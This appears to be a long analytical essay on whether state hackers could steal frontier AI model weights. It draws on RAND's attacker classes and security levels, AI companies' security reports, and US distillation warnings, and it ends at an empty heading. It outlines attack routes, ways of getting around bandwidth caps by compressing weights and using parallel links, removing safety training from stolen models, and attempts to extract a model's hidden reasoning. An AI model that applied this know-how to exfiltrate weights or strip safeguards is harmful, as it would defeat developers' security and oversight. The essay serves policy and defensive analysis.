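# The weights-theft argument: why state hackers stealing frontier AI models matters

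## What does the weights-theft argument say?

The weights-theft argument is about espionage against the companies that build artificial intelligence. A leading AI model costs its developer billions of dollars, but the finished product is a computer file. According to the argument, if a rival state's hackers copied that file, the state would immediately have what the developer had paid for, at almost no cost, and the developer's country would lose its lead in the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. Days earlier, the American research organisation RAND (2024) had published the standard study of how attackers could steal such files and how companies could protect them.

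### What a thief would be copying

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. Most of the calculations multiply numbers that represent the text by numbers that belong to the model, called weights. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, has enough weights to fill terabytes of storage.

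A developer sets a model's weights through training. The developer starts with random values, runs a passage of text through the network, measures how badly it predicted the next token, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer repeats this on thousands of specialised chips, across more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, skips nearly all of these steps. The weights stay fixed, and the computer makes one pass through the arithmetic for each token of output.

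Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for a thousand tokens of inference. At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Training has since become more expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a roughly tenfold rise in the cost of the largest training run since GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs make up only a small fraction of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development, so a finished model also depends on many earlier experiments, including failed ones. A model whose final run costs hundreds of millions of dollars can therefore require an investment of billions. Anthropic, another leading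 developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

A single answer from a model is cheap, but serving millions of customers is expensive. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on computing for training. A thief would pay a small fraction of that inference bill to run a stolen model for one intelligence agency, but would need a fleet of chips comparable to the developer's to run a national economy on it.

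### Why RAND singled out the weights

An AI company has other things worth stealing, including its training data, its source code and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. RAND chose to study the weights because they are the product of all the costly inputs to a model. A rival would need the data, computing power and training methods to reproduce the model from scratch. RAND says a rival with a copy of the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power for inference, and might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

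RAND's other reason was that weights are easier to guard than architectures or training data. An engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in memory, and many employees have to know it. Training data often come from public sources. The weights are a huge file that hardly anyone needs to read in full, so a company can let staff use the model through an interface that makes copying hard. This doesn't quite fit the popular picture of a spy slipping the file into a pocket. RAND considered the weights the most valuable target, but also one that a company could realistically hope to defend.

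Sella Nevo, the lead author, put the thief's side of the ledger more bluntly in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A thief might lack some details of the architecture and would need people who understand machine learning, but he called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. He also stressed what the thief leaves behind. A developer can watch what customers ask of a model on its own servers, and can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who runs the model on private machines escapes the monitoring, and can train the refusals away. Nevo's evidence was Llama, a Meta model that leaked in 2023, after which it became clear that such guardrails do not survive in other hands. (He did not think much of it as a security failure, since Meta had been giving the model to almost anyone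 who asked.)

### The argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had written an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft egregiously insufficient, sent it to board members after a security incident, and received a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him and told staff that he had leaked information; he says the company also named the memo as a major reason. Lawfare noted that when the essays came out, he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. In a *Fortune* profile, Goldman (2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion and described his influence as reaching Washington.

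Two terms carry much of the weight in what he wrote. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that. His chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", moves quickly and mixes argument with alarm, but its reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. A finished model is a file.
2. A determined state can take the file.
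3. Whoever holds the file matches the developer, without the developer's spending.
4. If the model in the file can do the work of AI researchers, the thief can set it to building its own successor, and so start a separate run of accelerating progress.
5. The developer's country then loses its lead, and with the lead both a military advantage and the time it needs to make AI safe.

He concludes that AI companies need security that can withstand the most capable states, and that they must start building it years before there are models that require it.

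Aschenbrenner cited past espionage as evidence that states can take what they want. Intelligence services have broken into iPhones using only a phone number, and into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no connection to the internet. He wrote that AI companies protected themselves about as well as ordinary startups. He thought Google had the best security of them all, but according to a US indictment, an engineer there got AI code out by pasting it into a notes application and exporting the notes as PDFs.

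Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Under premise 3, the thief has a model as good as the leader's on the day of the theft (model parity). It does not follow that the thief can keep up when the leader's next model arrives (race parity). Premise 4 is meant to explain why the thief could keep up. Aschenbrenner expected that once AI systems could do AI research, each generation would build a better one, faster, in what he and others call an intelligence explosion. He was especially worried that an automated researcher would be stolen just before that point. A country that had been far behind could put the stolen model to work at once, and in his words any American lead "would vanish".

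A stolen AI researcher would still need chips and electricity to run. In a companion chapter, *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that China could build the data centres. It had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and he thought the chips it could already make were good enough, though more expensive. Premise 4 requires some such assumption about chips and power.

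He illustrated the value of a lead with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in weapons destroyed Iraq's army, one of the world's largest, in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI scientists would do decades of military research in that time. A longer lead also improves safety. A country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems are under control.

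He says "years before" in his conclusion because state-proof protection would require new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take several rounds of trial and error. In 2024 he considered AGI a real possibility within three or four years. A country that reached the threshold without this protection would have to either continue and let its rival steal the result, or pause until its security caught up and risk losing its lead.

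### The limits he set himself

Aschenbrenner's case for guarding weights was about models that did not yet exist. He thought the weights of 2024 were worth little to China, and wrote that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not help it much. The thief would get one product, soon out of date, and would not learn how to make the next one.

He wanted algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply, locked down immediately. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. Two years of exclusive methods would then be equivalent to having a data centre ten times larger, and four years to one a hundred times larger. He reckoned that American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a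 single year of leaked methods would cancel their effect. Methods are also easier to pass on than weights, since someone who knows them could explain the essentials in an hour's call. He forecast that the companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

In 2024, the argument's author ranked protecting weights as less urgent than protecting the methods used to build models. Protecting weights becomes more urgent as models improve. A thief could not have used GPT-4 to find out how to build GPT-5, but could put a stolen automated researcher to work on building its successor. Stealing the weights would then go a long way towards stealing the methods too.

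### Three different harms

Aschenbrenner describes the consequences of theft in one breath, but they are separate, and they do not all depend on the same premises.

The consequence that gets the most attention is a rival state catching up. That happens only if every step in the argument holds, including that the thief can run the model at scale and improve on it.

A stolen model can give rogue states and terrorists dangerous abilities even if it is well behind the best models. It could help North Korea make biological weapons if it were good enough for that job, even if North Korea remained far behind the United States in AI. Aschenbrenner compares this with nuclear weapons, which the United States tries to keep from hostile governments even though its own arsenal would still be far larger. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would soon be outdated. Nevo thought this mattered for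 competition between great powers, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He thought it hardly mattered for someone who wants to do something terrible, even if the developer has a better model a few months later.

A theft could also do damage by setting off a rushed race, even if the thief never catches up. If the theft cut the United States' lead from two years to two months, each side would expect the other to overtake it and would be tempted to skip safety work. Aschenbrenner thought such a close race was the most dangerous outcome. The race depends at least as much on what governments believe about the theft as on what the thief can do with the stolen weights, because a government that overestimated a stolen model would race just as hard as one that judged it correctly.

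### The atomic-bomb comparisons

Aschenbrenner compares the theft of weights to the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He made a similar comparison to Patel, saying that the thief makes a replica of the bomb and is ready to use it.

Comparing stolen weights to a duplicated bomb both understates and overstates the threat. A bomb works only once, but it needs nothing further from its owner. A thief with a model's weights can copy them without limit and use them indefinitely, but running each copy requires AI chips and power. The number of copies at work therefore depends on hardware that the thief has not stolen. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* listed an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A thief could run only as many as its own chips could support.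 A model's rightful owner is also limited by hardware. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic told investors that deploying its models, like training them, depends on enormous and growing amounts of computing power.

Stolen weights may be more like a stolen bomb design than a stolen bomb, because a country that steals a design still has to build the plants that make the explosive. Patel pointed out that Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, ordered Soviet physicists to copy the American device although they believed their own design was better. Patel took this as a sign that rivals tend to reach the same invention at about the same time, with or without spies. Aschenbrenner replied that even six months or a year would make a huge difference.

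Aschenbrenner's other nuclear story begins in 1940, when Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work in a reactor. Leo Szilard, a fellow physicist, begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but then agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and ruled graphite out. With no published American figure to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it.

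Fermi kept a research finding out of a journal, and nobody stole anything, so the episode supports Aschenbrenner's case for guarding methods but has little bearing on the theft of a finished weights file. Aschenbrenner told the story when Patel asked why Chinese researchers could not simply discover the next training method themselves; his answer began "I don't know". Secrecy helped in 1941 because Bothe, on the German side, had made a measurement error. Without that error, Fermi's silence would have gained the Americans very little.

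## Could state hackers take the weights?

The weights-theft argument depends on a state being able to copy a model's weights. Aschenbrenner supported that premise with examples of past espionage. RAND researchers asked people who secure computer systems for governments and AI companies which methods of theft would work and which attackers could carry them out.

### How RAND rated the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so in the past. Six were government specialists in information security, and the other eight came from the security industry or studied insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights. It listed a vector only if there was a documented real-world success, if most of the experts who commented on the vector agreed that it was new but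 likely, or if several experts described cases that never became public.

RAND sorts the attack vectors into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and finding a way around that system. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Attackers have also put spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a company that sells protection against spyware. The other five categories are attacks on AI software itself, access to supposedly unreachable networks (by eavesdropping, for instance), physical access to machines, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

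RAND then divided attackers into five classes by operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), and scored every vector for every class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score is a rough likelihood that a single operation by the class's most capable member could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. The attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A 5 for states therefore doesn't mean that a state would probably succeed in stealing Google's best model. But a state can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds would be 88 per cent.

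Eight of the vectors scored 1 for amateurs, criminals and insiders but higher for states. Much of the difference comes from money that states have already spent. A criminal gang that wants a rare software flaw has to buy or find one, while an intelligence service may already have one from an earlier operation and can reuse it at little cost. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the FBI's director that implied China had more than 175,000 hackers.

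### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about OC4, the routine operations of leading intelligence services, and OC5. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks, which recover data from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and about whether states hold large stocks of zero-days, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. They disagreed even more about defence. Some thought that measures designed to stop criminals would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously slow a top state's priority operation. RAND's figures for states are a "center of mass" of such opinions rather than measurements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

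Counting known attacks would not settle the dispute, because the public record leaves out most of the relevant cases. Most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that, and people who spend their careers on foreign spies may overrate them. Still, the known cases are skewed toward clumsy attacks, because defenders are more likely to catch those.

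### Five levels of protection

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level that should stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | Industry best practice throughout; weights on servers only, never on laptops |
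| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading intelligence services | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | Completely isolated network, highly trusted suppliers only, eight independent layers |

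RAND used the scores to assign most defences to security levels. A defence against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that attack. For example, if criminals score 1 and intelligence services score 3, the defence first appears at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that one failed defence would not expose everything.

At SL3, a developer lets fewer people access the weights and requires them to use software that resists copying. At SL4, it moves the most critical protections from software into hardware, which may mean setting up its data centres differently. It also adopts confidential computing, in which chips protect data even while processing it, and vets its investors.

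SL5 requires a network with no connection to the outside world, where even people with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND makes an exception for models in production use, which need some connection to the customers they serve. It proposed developing special devices for these models, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that hold banks' encryption keys. In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", that some of the work could take years, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It was also more guarded about how well SL5 would work, writing that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

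### Slowing the file down

A developer can also assume that an intruder will get in, and limit how fast data can get out. A 2-terabyte weights file (16 trillion bits) takes about 4.4 hours to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, so a thief could finish overnight. If the developer caps the connection at 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 185 days. The thief would have to go unnoticed that whole time, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

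The thief can cut the 185 days to 46 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. Using ten capped connections at once brings that below five days. The cap does not stop someone who carries out a storage drive, or a rival who uses distillation, training its own model on the outputs that the cap is meant to let through.

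A limit on outgoing data has to leave enough bandwidth for paying customers. A token of English text is about four bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. A company that sends its customers ten million tokens per second needs about 320 megabits per second, which is enough to send out the whole weights file in 14 hours. To prevent this, the company would have to cap small groups of machines separately and stop a thief from combining their bandwidth. It would also need exceptions to the caps so that it could move the weights quickly to new data centres.

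RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view is reasonable for some systems. A tight cap around a research cluster disrupts little work, but a cap around an entire customer-facing service either blocks customers or is loose enough for a thief to take the weights.

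### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once served on the White House National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story.

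Anthropic has a point, since outsiders can miss protections as well as holes. But the company had already conceded the main issue in its August 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of its own models. The report's appendix on weight security describes protections, which the company calls ASL-3, against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic says these protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use chains of new zero-days, and that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

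ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names but come from different scales. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, or at least disgruntled employees, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet its own ASL-3 standard and still fall a little short of RAND's SL3, which is roughly what the *Financial Times* reported.

Anthropic lists ten controls in the report. It limits outgoing bandwidth and requires two people to approve access to the weights. It restricts which programs can run, which devices can connect and where cloud storage can be located. Staff log in with hardware keys, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company divides its network into segments, monitors activity centrally for anomalies and rejects privileged operations from unapproved places. It redacted its caveats on six of the controls without saying which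 six, so outsiders can't tell which ones are weaker than described.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. Its models are improving faster than its defences. As it makes distillation and anonymous access harder, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

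In April 2026 Anthropic put security ahead of other work. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Its reason was that Mythos, its most capable model line, had become good enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

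These are real improvements, but Anthropic's models could advance faster than its security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its July 2027 target for a broad hardening of internal systems. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, but had postponed the matching physical security. It planned to run some inference in isolation soon. Aschenbrenner had warned that companies would need to start securing their systems years before such models arrived.

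### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defences

RAND scored its attackers in 2024, before AI models could do much hacking on their own. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two zero-days by itself and chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

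The institute's network had no active defenders, though, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The security company Irregular also tested the first Astra model and found clearer limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose to 100 per cent, from 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its score for evading detection barely rose, from 51 per cent to 52. The evasion score may matter most for weights theft, because a thief who has to copy terabytes through a capped connection needs to stay hidden for weeks.

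AI also changes who can attack. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a bug-hunting effort used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT in the same month. Criminals using such models may no longer fit RAND's OC3 category. A major state could already do most of this, so AI mainly increases the number of operations it can run. RAND assumed that even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently, because each takes a dedicated expert team and immense resources. If models can do much of the team's work, a state can mount these operations more often.

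Defenders can use the same abilities. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating-system kernel, seL4. The work is directly relevant to two tasks on RAND's lists that used to require scarce specialists. An SL4 developer should be able to find zero-days itself, and an SL5 developer should formally verify key hardware.

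However, a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove, and often only under stated conditions. Some of the October proofs apply to single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a set size. More importantly, verifying software doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an engineer or compromising a supplier. RAND stresses that strength in one category of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. An attacker needs only one route that works, so easier verification helps defenders less than easier hacking helps attackers, at least until companies also secure the routes that don't run through software.

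### The known losses

When RAND published its study, it counted one certain leak of a leading model, Llama in 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral. An employee of an early Mistral customer had released a compressed version of the model, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither case shows what a state could do against guarded weights, but the Mistral leak shows that a compressed copy can be worth having and that a customer's staff can be the weak point.

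The best-known case with a link to a state is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who exported company files as PDFs. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, not a model's weights. His case is evidence that insiders can get valuable material out of a rich and careful company by simple means, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could do the same with a file of several terabytes.

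Faisal's account of the December 2026 assessments describes what could follow if a state stole a leading model, but mentions no case in which one had. That is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Until recently, states may not have thought the weights worth a major operation; Aschenbrenner himself considered those of 2024 nearly useless to China. A state that did succeed would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer would find nothing missing, because the thief takes a copy. The lack of a reported case is better evidence that no one is openly using a stolen model, since if a company sold one to the public, people could compare it with the original.

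A developer's own assurance is more reliable the faster it notices intruders. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They could use the models but could not reach the weights. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, but they had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

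## Would a stolen model make the thief an equal?

The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 lost access as soon as Anthropic shut them out. Someone who had copied the weights could still use the model. Stealing the weights gives the thief model parity immediately, but race parity, which means keeping up afterwards, takes several things that the weights file doesn't contain.

### What a thief gets at once

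As Nevo described, a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards. The thief can also train the model further for a particular job, and keeps any dangerous ability it has even after the developer has moved to a newer model.

A recent discovery about internet security shows how much this could matter. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means moving to newer standards built on different mathematics. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to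 develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

Those safeguards would not bind a thief who had the weights of one of these models. The thief would also know from the announcement that there was something to find. Even an ageing stolen model would stay useful for this until the owners of vulnerable systems switched to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Even after a switch, an intelligence service might still be able to read old encrypted messages it had stored.

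It isn't clear how much the thief would gain. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained." To find the same weaknesses, the thief would have to repeat the search with the stolen model. Stealing the researchers' notes might be easier than stealing terabytes of weights, but only the model could be used to look for other weaknesses. Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a theft would save them time on discoveries they could eventually make themselves.

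### What the thief still lacks

Suppose the thief has a fifth of the computing power that the developer uses for inference, and uses it equally well. It can then run about a fifth as many copies of the model, or 200,000 if the developer runs a million. A job that many copies can share, such as searching a country's software for flaws, takes the thief five times as long, but a job for a single copy takes the thief only as long as it takes the developer. Having less computing power therefore matters a great deal for running an economy or a large research programme, and much less for one weapons project.

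The thief probably would not use its chips as well as the developer uses its own. Developers tune their software to the chips they own, and a thief with different chips would have to rewrite much of it. AI is not yet much help with this. OpenAI's agents failed about 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Some analysts think computing power matters more than who has the best model. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that Chinese models might match American ones, but that the United States' real advantage was the total computing power it could devote to its models.

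The thief also gets only one model, while the developer keeps making new ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If the trend holds, a model stolen today will be competing in a year with models that have about ten times its horizon. The best public models have reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so their successors a year later would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

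The trend may not hold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, already put growth at about tenfold a year but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, the stolen model would trail by a factor of 3.3 after a year. A thief who got in once might get in again. By stealing a new model every six months, the thief could stay within a factor of about three of the leader, but would depend on the leader for every advance.

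To make further progress on its own, the thief would need the data, code and methods that produced the weights. Anthropic evidently thinks its own are still worth hiding. It gave METR extensive access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

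### If the stolen model can do research

The strongest reply to all this is Aschenbrenner's argument about automated researchers. A stolen model that could do AI research might work out the missing recipe and build its own successor. The thief would then no longer need to steal, and the date of the theft would matter less and less.

AI is much closer to this than it was when he wrote. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.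 METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

AI agents have sped up OpenAI's research but have not yet automated it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 per cent of the time. In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

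The models did badly on judgement in METR's tests. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A state that stole one of today's models would get a very productive assistant, but would need experienced researchers to direct it. China has many such researchers, while North Korea presumably has few.

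Even a fully automated researcher would need chips, and not only to think with. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, lays out the reasoning. Researchers find better training methods by having ideas and testing them, and the tests take computing power. In her simplest model, labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

research speed ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

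With ten times the labour and no more computing power for experiments, research goes only about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra reverses this calculation to estimate the increase in labour at Anthropic. She estimates that for overall progress to be twice as fast, the company must be finding better methods two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easy ideas are found first, she thinks the labour multiple may now be about ten. Anthropic's own staff put it at about 12.

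A thief with the leader's model but a fifth of the leader's chips would have a fifth of the AI labour and run a fifth of the experiments, so it would find better methods a fifth as fast. To match the leader's speed with so few experiments, it would need five times the leader's labour, and it would have to run that labour on a fifth of the chips. The theft could still triple the thief's previous speed, but the thief would keep falling behind, though more slowly than before.

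This rough model leaves out two things that help the thief. A country that is behind still has easier improvements left to find. A state can also put all its chips into a single project, while several American companies share their country's chips and use many of them to serve paying customers. If five companies split the leader's chips equally, a state with a fifth as many chips as the leader could match any one of them. Aschenbrenner thought China might also outbuild the United States and be less cautious, so having equally good models might be enough for it to win.

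*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes both the theft and the single project. Chinese spies steal a model that speeds up AI research in early 2027, and the Chinese government pools much of the country's computing power, but China still trails because it has fewer chips. The scenario is fiction and so isn't evidence, though Mowshowitz thinks, based on METR's findings, that actual AI research is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

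### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a rival learn from the leader without stealing the weights. In a September 2026 warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies also say distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

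Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has more detailed figures for its own model, Claude. The daily averages below assume that the traffic was spread over the whole period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
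| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says the companies used networks of fake accounts, some with stolen payment cards, to get around its ban on customers in China. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and saved answers for training.

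China rejects the charges. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". It adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

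The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies agree. They object to the scale, the disguises and the broken terms of use. But the agencies were careless with at least one set of dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out after mid-2025, and R1 was already public in January 2025. Anthropic's counts are more specific, but Anthropic is also the injured party, and outsiders can't check how it identified the companies.

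If the figures are even roughly right, Chinese companies already get much of what a theft would give them. A thief would have to supply its own chips, but Claude's answers to Alibaba ran on the chips that serve Anthropic's customers. The companies also put what they learn into models they built themselves and know how to improve. Alibaba used Claude to help with its research on model architecture, and SenseTime, another Chinese company, used it to launch and monitor training runs. This is the automated-researcher case on a small scale, without the theft. Claude's safeguards also don't carry over to a distilled model.

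But distillation yields an imitation, and only of models that a developer makes available. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos, which the general public can't use. Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Another lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, to find out how to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, but most of the tricks failed. A thief with the weights could read the full reasoning and use the stolen model to train its own models for as long as it liked.

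### What a theft would add for China

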